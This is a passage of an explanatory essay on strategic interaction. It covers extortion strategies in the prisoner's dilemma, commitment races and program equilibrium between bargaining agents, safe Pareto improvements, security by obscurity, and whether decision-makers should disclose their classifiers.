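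The extortioners beat their opponents, as the theory predicts. The program with a factor of 3 earned about 19 cents a round, and its opponents earned about 13. But it would have earned 37 cents if its opponents had always cooperated. The generous programs earned more than it did, about 24 cents. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68 per cent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated.

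A student who resisted by cooperating 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that students just hadn't had time to work out that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

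*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a different result from a later experiment, in which people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The experiment changed both the length of the game and what people knew, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. People may punish an opponent who might still change, or who deserves it, but see no point in punishing a program.

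Human extortioners also do better when their opponents have few alternatives. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied groups in which one member could replace another. Of the 29 players with this power in the main comparison, 13 behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1. The other 16 earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people played each other in several games. Attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, and in the others cooperation broke down.

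### Refusing to bend

The students who withheld cooperation were responding to the extortioner round by round. A reasoner could instead adopt a fixed strategy that makes extortion unprofitable. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies several classes of such strategies, called *unbending*. Against an unbending player, an extortioner's average payoff falls as its extortion factor rises, so it does best by asking for an equal split.

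The more generous of the programs in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment is an example. It enforces its own relation between the scores, which is that it falls short of 3 by three times as much as its opponent does. If e is the extortioner's average, the generous player's is therefore 3e − 6. Combining this with the extortioner's relation gives

e = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1).

An extortioner with a factor of 3 averages 2.5, and one with a factor of 2 averages 2.6. As the factor approaches 1 (equal shares), the average approaches 3. An extortioner that knows this and can change its strategy should stop extorting.

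An extortioner who can't or won't change is another matter. In the following table, each cell gives the manipulator's average and then the reasoner's:

| | Reasoner always cooperates | Reasoner is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays fairly | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Manipulator extorts with a factor of 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.5, 1.5 |

The reasoner loses about 0.41 by not bending to a manipulator that has already committed to extortion, while the manipulator loses 0.5 by extorting a reasoner that has already committed to not bending. Chen and Fu's strategies therefore give the reasoner something worth committing to, but they don't determine who commits first. A manipulator that has to choose before knowing which kind of reasoner it faces will extort unless it thinks the reasoner is at least 59 per cent likely to be unbending.

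Chen and Fu also find a limit on extortion that doesn't depend on timing. The usual claim that an extortioner never earns less than its opponent holds only if one-sided cooperation produces at least as much in total as mutual betrayal. The payoffs here meet that condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. In games where being betrayed is so harmful that the total is lower, an extortioner can earn less than its opponent.

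### A test for being exploited

In the comments under his post, Kokotajlo later suggested a more general defence. The reasoner weighs consequences as usual, but it also checks whether taking each option would amount to being exploited. If the answer is clearly yes, it refuses the option, however good the consequences look. Such a reasoner would turn down the 2 that a committed opponent leaves it.

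Like the phone dealer's test for fakes, the reasoner's test for exploitation can miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. A manipulator with a copy of the reasoner could search for an offer that exploits the reasoner without triggering the test. Kokotajlo proposes that the reasoner treat any offer that seems to come from such a search as exploitation. This works only if the reasoner realises that the manipulator has a copy.

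The test deters manipulators who take it into account, but another commenter objected that a manipulator may have committed earlier, making a sensible gamble that the reasoner would give in. Like the reasoner, he might then refuse to back down because doing so would lose him bargaining power.

Refusing is worthwhile only if few enough opponents have already committed, as with people who make threats regardless of the target's policy. In the division of 10, a reasoner who always yields gets at least 2 from every opponent. One who refuses anything below 5 gets 5 from opponents who respond to its policy and nothing from those already committed to taking 8. If the responsive opponents would take 8 from a reasoner who yields, refusing is better on average as long as fewer than 60 per cent of opponents have already committed.

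That share isn't fixed either. A manipulator who commits without knowing the reasoner's policy gets 8 if the reasoner yields and nothing if it refuses, while asking for half gets him 5. He should commit if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 37.5 per cent. He is deterred by his belief about reasoners in general, which a single reasoner doesn't change by installing the test in private.

Yudkowsky took a harder line in the same discussion, arguing that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. He would use his rule for unfair splits, which here means accepting the 2 with a probability just under 5/8. This is better than always yielding if fewer than about 80 per cent of opponents are immovable, whereas outright refusal is better than always yielding only if fewer than 60 per cent are.

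But the softer rule is a weaker deterrent when the opponent has to guess whether the reasoner follows it. If he commits and the reasoner does follow it, he loses almost nothing, because he still averages just under 5. If the reasoner turns out to be one who yields, he gains 3. He should therefore commit unless he is nearly certain that the reasoner follows the rule. If the rule is instead to accept only half the time, he averages 4 against it, and he is deterred once he thinks the chance of meeting such a reasoner is above 75 per cent. Refusing more often thus deters badly informed opponents better, but the reasoner loses more by it.

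Kokotajlo accepted part of the objection. He pointed out that a rock can't be exploited, and neither can an agent who never gives in to threats, but someone might still harm that agent without profiting from it. He remains fairly optimistic because he expects most agents to have some defence against exploitation, whether from evolution, culture or design. If he is right, committing early to exploiting them will usually be a bad gamble.

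### Programs that read each other

Committers collide because each binds itself without knowing what the other has done. They could avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea under the name *program equilibrium*. In his model, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites an early example by McAfee, a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other player's program has identical code, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, they both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then betray them and they would get at most 1 instead of 3. A similar program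 for dividing 10 would take 5 if the other program is identical and 8 if it isn't.

But comparing code character by character is fragile. If two people write this program in slightly different ways, their code won't match, so both programs take 8 and both people get nothing. Later researchers looked for programs that can cooperate without being exact copies. In a design by Oesterheld, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Because of the outright cooperation, two such programs don't simulate each other forever, and every chain of simulations ends in cooperation. Against a program that always betrays, it cooperates only 1 per cent of the time.

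This protects willing cooperators from betrayal, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, neither person gets anything.

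Each person could submit a flexible program, which demands its owner's favourite slot but gives in if the other program always demands the other slot. It takes advantage of programs that yield and avoids a clash with programs that don't. But the best reply to it is a program that never gives in, so if each person expects the other to be flexible, both submit the stubborn program and the meeting never happens. The assistants can read each other's code perfectly, but the race has moved from the choice of slot to the choice of program, which each owner had to make before seeing what the other would submit.

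### Deciding before learning

A committed opponent gets 8 because the reasoner learns of the commitment and adjusts to it. An agent that follows an *updateless* decision theory doesn't adjust. It chooses the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs and follows it whatever it learns later. If that policy was to refuse unfair divisions, it still refuses them after learning that its opponent has committed, just as the functional reasoner refuses blackmail even after receiving the letter.

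Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as part of the race rather than a way out of it. It is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible. But a real agent can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs immediately, so it has to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. It may bind itself to something absurd if it stops too soon, but if it thinks for too long, it may learn about the other side's commitments and start adjusting to them.

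In 2024, Martín Soto made the broader criticism that bargaining power fundamentally trades off against the ability to respond well to new information, and that the right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Those beliefs are bound to leave out a lot, especially about a world full of other agents making their own plans.

In the division example, suppose an updateless agent starts out believing that 10 per cent of its opponents are immovable. Refusing anything below 5 looks good, with an expected payoff of 4.5. If the true figure is 90 per cent, the agent averages only 0.5, while one that always yields gets 2. An ordinary agent would notice the repeated failures and change its policy. The updateless agent can do so only if its original policy allowed for this, and an opponent who knows that it did has a reason to hold out until the agent changes.

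A commenter replied to Soto that agents should choose their decision theory strategically. An agent could give its opponents the best result when they openly cooperate on terms it considers fair, and make sure they never gain by committing to anything else. It could then learn as much as it liked about them without being at a disadvantage. Soto agreed that this might work well in practice against many likely opponents. But an opponent with a different idea of fairness could adopt the same plan and punish the first agent for its terms, so the plan still depends on what each side expects of the other.

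Some people have suggested that the reasoner could avoid learning about its opponents until it has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally took this view of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from causing a disaster. Committing in ignorance protects each side from the other's influence but makes their commitments more likely to conflict.

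Another proposal is to require a delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each side can confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the other did. Two parties who have both claimed 8 would then see the problem in time to withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the delay can start a new race to confirm first.

### Limiting the damage

If the two sides can't reliably prevent collisions, they may still be able to make them less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* for this purpose. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is safe if this holds however the two sides would originally have bargained, so they can adopt it without agreeing on what is fair.

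DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory but could hold a lottery for it, with each having the same chance of winning as in the war. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the war would cost each side 2, and the first country would win 70 per cent of the time. War is then worth 5 to the first country and 1 to the second, while the lottery is worth 7 and 3, so both gain and the stronger country keeps its advantage.

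*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay £1,000 to stop someone from burning down his shop. He makes himself care just as much about a worthless statue in the yard, so he would pay £1,000 to save that too. An extortionist can threaten the statue and expect the same payment. If the shopkeeper refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the town loses a statue instead of a shop. This limits the harm from extortion but doesn't deter it, because the shopkeeper is no harder to exploit than before.

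DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe improvements out of programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program first computes what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the original strategies. With the two assistants, the improvement could be to replace any clash with the third slot, which is worth 1 to each person instead of nothing. A person who is sure the other side won't punish a willingness to renegotiate loses nothing by submitting such a program.

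The two sides still have to name the same improvement, which is a smaller version of the original bargaining problem. In the paper's solution, each program lists a set of results it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about what each side believes, both sides are willing to list enough results to guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the least a side could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

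In the meeting example, this guarantees 1 to each person. If the only efficient divisions of 10 are 8 and 2, 5 and 5, and 2 and 8, it guarantees 2 to each party. That is what a party would get by giving in completely, but it is better than a collision. The paper shows that the guarantee can't be higher in general. If an efficient division gives one side everything, the other side's guarantee can be zero.

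The result assumes that each side can read the other's program exactly, which people and governments can't do. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify only after the fact. For some settings, they find efficient ways to tell whether such an improvement exists, and for others they prove that the question is computationally hard.

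Making collisions less harmful can encourage the commitments that cause them. Suppose two parties who collide over the 10 now get 2 each instead of nothing. If they still commit 60 per cent of the time, each party's average rises from 3.2 to 3.92. But committing now brings in 8 if the other party waits and 2 if it commits, while waiting brings in 5 or 2 in those same cases. Committing is never worse and sometimes better, so in the symmetric equilibrium both parties always commit. They then get 2 each, less than the 3.2 they averaged when collisions left them with nothing.

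DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares programs while holding each side's beliefs about the other fixed. One remedy is to take part in a safe improvement only if the other side's demand is no higher than it would have been without the improvement. This condition is hard to verify, because it depends on what the other side would have demanded in a situation that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe improvements, published in April 2026 (*Summer Update 2026*), lists how to state the condition precisely as an open question.

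## Does hiding the method protect the reasoner?

Programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. A reasoner who fears exploitation may instead hide its decision method so that a manipulator can't study it. The arms-race argument assumes that the manipulator knows how the reasoner decides, so hiding the method might seem to prevent the race.

### Keys and designs

Designers of codes have long distrusted the idea that hiding a method provides protection. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) traces the argument to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same point in the maxim "the enemy knows the system".

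Kerckhoffs advised keeping only a cipher's key secret. The key might be a number that the operator sets each morning. Many people have to know the design, including the soldiers who use the machine and the engineers who built it, and the enemy may capture one of them. If the design leaks, the army has to replace every machine, whereas the operator can replace a leaked key by picking another number. A good key is also hard to guess. One with 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an enemy who had the design and tried a trillion values a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

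The checker who inspects document A three times in four already follows this advice. She can publish the probabilities, which are the design, as long as she keeps each day's new random draw secret, since the draw is the key.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, argues that this tradition assumes too strong an attacker. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Diffie and Hellman later assumed one with limited computing power, which is more realistic. But cryptographers still tacitly assume that if some algorithm can break a system, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic proposes to model both attackers and defenders as having limited powers of logic and programming.

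His point counts against the first premise of the arms-race argument, because a manipulator can know a method in full without knowing its weakness. People played the Go program KataGo for years before a trained attacker exposed its weakness.

However, a weakness that is hard for a manipulator to find is usually also hard for the reasoner to find and repair, and the reasoner can't tell how close anyone else is to finding it.

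### Who examines a closed system

Outsiders can help find flaws, but secrecy may keep the helpful ones away. In Park and Park's model, good and bad hackers each choose a system to examine, and a hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to everyone else examining it. Good hackers report the flaw so the owner can fix it, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. Both groups are equally skilled, but bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw.

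Suppose a flaw is worth £1,000 to a good hacker, in fees and reputation, and £50,000 to a bad one, and examining the closed system costs £5,000. No good hacker will examine it, so secrecy keeps out everyone who would have reported the flaw. A bad hacker who competes with nine equally skilled people on the open system expects to gain £5,000, but could make £45,000 as the only person examining the closed one.

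In the full model, hackers vary more than this, and some good ones do examine closed systems. Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, a bad hacker is still more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, and a good hacker is less likely to.

The number of hackers matters because a system is also safe if nobody examines it. If five hackers examine a system on average, the chance that none do is below 1 per cent. If the average is one, that chance can be as high as 37 per cent, so obscurity may still protect something that few people want to attack. The proof also requires that some good hackers can examine open systems for nothing. Park and Park say the result doesn't automatically hold if everyone has to pay a little, although they expect open systems to be safer then too.

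Openness also helps only if the owner can act on the reports. A company can repair its software in a week, but a person with a weakness for flattery gains much less from being told about it.

### Hiding a patrol

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which secrecy clearly helps. A small police station protects districts A, B and C. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker picks one district. If no patrol is there, he gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the station loses the same amount. If a patrol is there, neither side gains or loses anything.

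With one patrol, the station's best plan is to guard A and B half the time each, and it loses 6 on average. Suppose it shows both patrols on the better days. Its best plan is then to guard A and B seven-eighths of the time each, and C a quarter of the time. Attacking any district then gains the attacker 1.5 on average, so the station loses 1.5.

Now suppose the second patrol always wears plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell whether there is another. On two-patrol days, the station guards A and B all the time and leaves C open. On average, attacking A or B gains him 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on two-patrol days, or 3 overall. That is more than the 2 he could get in C, so he keeps attacking A or B, and on two-patrol days he always fails.

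| Station's policy | Result with one patrol | Result with two patrols | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every patrol | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| Hide the second patrol | −6 | 0 | −3 |

This plan would fail if more than two-thirds of days had two patrols, because A and B would then be worth less than 2 to the attacker and he would turn to C.

Guo and colleagues prove that when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, a defender who can hide resources never does worse in equilibrium than one who reveals them all. The attacker has to use the same plan on all the days that look alike to him, and that plan may not be his best one for each of them. Because their interests are strictly opposed, the defender does better whenever the attacker's plan falls short of his best.

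The answer changes if the station gains 8 by catching the attacker in C, perhaps because a camera there would help to convict him. His own payoffs stay the same. If the station shows both patrols, it can make all three districts equally attractive to him, then guard C very slightly less so that he goes there. It catches him a quarter of the time, so its average result is 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. If it hides the second patrol, the attacker never goes near C and the station gets 0. In general, if catching him in C is worth R to the station, showing both patrols gives it an average of R/4 − 1.5, which is better than hiding one when R is more than 6.

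Disclosure helps the station by letting it steer the attacker to the place where it would most like to meet him. In a zero-sum game there is no such place, because anything better for the station is worse for the attacker by the same amount. Guo and colleagues found in their experiments that secrecy tends to be the better choice only when the game is close to zero-sum. They think many real security problems are close to zero-sum, which would explain why police forces use plainclothes officers.

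But the station in this example hides the number of patrols on duty, not its method. In equilibrium, the attacker correctly expects any second patrol to be in plain clothes, so the station could publish that policy without helping the attacker. The number of patrols is like Kerckhoffs's key, because it changes from day to day and yesterday's number doesn't reveal today's.

### Guessing the pass mark

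Hiding the rule can backfire, even when people are trying to game it. A *classifier* is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. *Strategic classification* is the study of how to design classifiers when people can change the information a classifier uses, for instance by opening extra credit cards to improve a credit score. According to Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), most of this research assumes that people know the rule, and there is no standard model yet for cases where they know only part of it.

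Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 99, with 1 per cent of applicants at each score. Applicants who naturally score 60 or more will repay, and the rest won't. Anyone can add up to 10 points through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay, and will do so if they think it will get them the loan. The bank knows this and sets the pass mark at 70. If it publishes the mark, applicants who naturally score 60 to 69 raise their scores to 70 and pass. Those below 60 can't reach it, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and no one else.

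Suppose the bank hides the mark, and applicants compare notes with friends and conclude that it is 68. Those who naturally score 58 to 67 raise their scores to 68 and fail. Those who naturally score 68 or 69 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. The bank turns away everyone who naturally scores 60 to 69, or 10 per cent of all applicants, although they would all have repaid.

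*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the classifier's error when people respond to their own estimate of it, minus its error when they respond to the real one. Here the price of opacity is 10 percentage points, even though the applicants' estimate was nearly right. Only 2 per cent of unaltered applications would get a different result with a pass mark of 68 than with one of 70. But people who game a rule usually stop just above what they believe the pass mark to be, so if that belief is slightly too low, they all fail.

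The price can also be negative. Suppose another bank ignores the possibility of gaming and sets the pass mark at 60. These are the errors of both banks:

| Pass mark | Applicants know the mark | They guess 2 too low | They guess 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ignores gaming) | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| 70 (allows for gaming) | 0% | 10% | 2% |

Secrecy helps the bank that ignored gaming, because applicants who would have cheated their way to exactly 60 now miss it or give up. But it hurts the bank that allowed for gaming, because that bank was relying on good applicants to know how far to raise their scores. A bank could also allow for what applicants believed if it knew their beliefs, but hiding the rule usually keeps it from knowing how people will respond.

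A hidden rule rarely stays completely hidden. Ghalme and colleagues mention a project in which people in Germany donated data to help work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, secrecy harmed applicants more if they had few social connections, because they had fewer people to learn from.

### Rules that change in secret

Hiding each new rule until the manipulator works it out can hurt a reasoner who keeps adapting. Suppose everyone knows the bank's pass mark was 70 last year, and the bank secretly raises it to 71. Applicants who naturally score 60 to 69 raise their scores to 70 and fail, as do those already at 70. The bank loses 11 per cent of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If it had announced the change, it would have lost only those at 60, who can't reach 71.

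*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies how bad this can get. People arrive one at a time and alter their features, which are whatever the classifier observes about them. The decision-maker sees only the altered features, classifies the person, then learns the correct classification and may revise the rule. If the current rule is hidden, each person responds to a weighted average of past rules, where a rule's weight shrinks by a factor γ with each round further back.

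Compared with the usual case, in which people see the current rule, hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. At that value, a new rule has to run for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of what people respond to, so until then they can keep responding mainly to the old one.

In other cases, the number of mistakes is multiplied by k, the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same altered features. Suppose 20 kinds of applicant can make themselves look like a steady earner with two credit cards. When the rule is public, researchers usually assume that someone with no chance of passing doesn't alter the application, so the bank sees that person's true features. An applicant who misjudges a hidden rule may alter the application and still be rejected, and the bank then can't tell which of the 20 kinds it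 has rejected. Shao and colleagues show that the same k-fold increase can occur with a public rule if applicants with no chance of passing alter their features anyway.

These are worst-case results. An adversary may choose who arrives and in what order, as long as some available rule would have classified everyone correctly. When several alterations look equally good, people may choose the one that causes the decision-maker the most trouble. The decision-maker also can't randomise. Real applicants are not trying to maximise a bank's mistakes, so secrecy would probably add fewer mistakes than these multiples suggest.

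In this model, hiding a rule does harm only when the rule also changes. A bank that already had the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, because applicants could infer the current rule exactly from past ones. For the same reason, its secrecy would achieve nothing. If a reasoner revises a method after every loss and hides each revision, both honest and dishonest people have to guess what the current method is.

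### Disclosing part of the rule

A decision-maker can reveal part of its method instead of publishing or hiding all of it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decision-maker can announce a list of possible rules that must include the real one. People start with beliefs about which rule is in use, eliminate any that are not on the list, and then decide whether changing their features is worthwhile.

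They give the example of a technology firm that tells job candidates which topics to expect in the interview. To put numbers on this, suppose the firm always asks about one topic, candidates think any of ten is equally likely, and only those who have prepared the topic pass. The job is worth 100 to a candidate. Preparing a topic costs a qualified candidate 15, but it costs an unqualified one 60 because they have to memorise the answers.

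If the firm says nothing, preparing a topic gives a one-in-ten chance of the job and is worth 10, so nobody prepares and the firm rejects everyone. If it names the topic, preparing is worth 100, so everyone prepares and passes. If it names two topics and says it will ask about one, preparing either is worth 50. Qualified candidates prepare both and pass, while unqualified ones give up. Any list of two to six topics would work equally well.

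A firm could publish this policy in full without weakening it, as long as the choice between the listed topics stays secret. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally hard if people's initial beliefs can take any form, even when a single number measures how qualified each person is. They find efficient solutions when those beliefs are spread evenly over the possible rules.

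### An experiment in Kenya

In theory, then, disclosure may raise or lower a rule's error. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as Kenyan lenders' apps do to score borrowers. In some weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use led it to classify them as high earners. In other weeks, it rewarded them for seeming intelligent or for appearing to have some other characteristic.

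The experimenters first paid people to change their habits, to measure how easily each habit could be changed. Payment had 49 times as much effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours. They then built two kinds of rule. The standard rules used whichever habits best predicted a characteristic when nobody was trying to game them. The *robust* rules gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake. For example, the standard rule for income deducted about 0.4 shillings for each text sent, and the robust one deducted about 0.1.

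Each participant was randomly assigned one of the two kinds of rule, and randomly assigned to see it or not. Those who saw the rule got its formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn if they changed their habits. The others learned only which characteristic the app was meant to guess and how much they could earn.

The 2020 paper reported that disclosure made the predictions of standard rules 23 per cent worse on average, and that robust rules reduced this loss to about 8 per cent. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, keeps the first figure and raises the second to 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. It measures error as the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known each person's true characteristic.

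| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

The increase for the robust rules in this table is 11 per cent. The published figure is 9.3 per cent, apparently because it estimates what a lender would lose by switching from a secret standard rule to a public robust one. A lender that already used a secret robust rule would lose slightly more by making it public.

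Secrecy did help the decision-maker in this experiment, even with rules designed to withstand gaming, partly because people who couldn't see the formula mostly failed to guess it. Their habits moved in the direction the rule rewarded in only 39 per cent of the cases that Björkegren and colleagues estimated, compared with 75 per cent for people who could see the formula. Most of them had no close estimate to act on, unlike the applicants who thought the pass mark was 68.

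They also had little time to form one. Each challenge lasted a week, and no one got a hidden challenge after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. Borrowers who use a lender's app for years can share what they learn, and lenders have already faced fraud from customers who learned which habits raise their credit limits. The experiment therefore measures how well secrecy works at first. The rules were also weak predictors, since phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. Disclosure might do more or less damage to a better rule.

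Hidden robust rules did about as well as hidden standard ones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. A lender could therefore use a robust rule and still keep it secret. If the rule leaked, the lender's error would rise by about 11 per cent instead of 23. This follows the spirit of Kerckhoffs's advice, since the lender gets some benefit from secrecy without depending on it.

### What a hidden method can't do

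A lender can count the mistakes that secrecy prevents, but some of the losses from secrecy are harder to see. A hidden method, like a secret audit, deters nobody. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines that Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but would lose a day's earnings of $300. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this will take the briefcase, but if Jones would go to court out of anger, a thief who knows that will leave it alone.

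If Jones hides his temper, Smith has to go by how people in general react, and Jones may lose the briefcase and then another $300 in court.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to trust the reasoner. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, with a *straightforward maximiser*, who betrays anyone whenever she would gain by it. Only constrained maximisers would find partners if people were transparent, but straightforward maximisers would do better if people were completely opaque. Gauthier thinks that real people are *translucent*: others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

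He works out how translucent they have to be. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the extortion game (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for betraying, 5 and 0 if only one betrays). Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. The average payoffs are then

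constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, the results are as follows:

| How well people read each other | p | q | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Fairly well | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Poorly | 60% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The constrained maximiser does better when p is more than 2.5 times q. If only a quarter of the population are like her, p must be more than 3.5 times q. She therefore gains by being easy to read and by learning to read others, and hiding her method would hurt her.

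A manipulator gains by appearing to have the same disposition. Frank argues that emotions make this disposition hard to fake, because people can't fully control signs such as blushing or a change in voice. In an experiment he published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, people who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether their partners would betray them in a single prisoner's dilemma.

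Reading people takes effort, however, and Frank uses this to explain why honest people and cheats can coexist. Suppose an honest person gets 3 from an honest partner and nothing from a cheat. By giving up 0.6 to check, she can find an honest partner for certain, which leaves her with 2.4. If she doesn't check and a share h of people are honest, she averages 3h, so checking is worthwhile only if fewer than 80 per cent of people are honest. Above that level, nobody checks, and cheats do better than honest people and become more common. Below it, honest people check and deal only with each other, the cheats get 1 each, and the honest share grows. The population therefore settles at about 80 per cent honest, and neither side needs to keep improving its methods.

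A reasoner can reveal its disposition without revealing everything else. For example, a buyer can make it clear that she walks away from unfair offers without saying how much the goods are worth to her. The advertiser, by learning to bid, revealed its own valuation to the platform. But if a reasoner also hides its disposition, others can't verify that it is honest, even when it is. Careful partners will avoid it and earn 2.4 with each other, while it has to deal with the cheats they turned away and earns at most 1.
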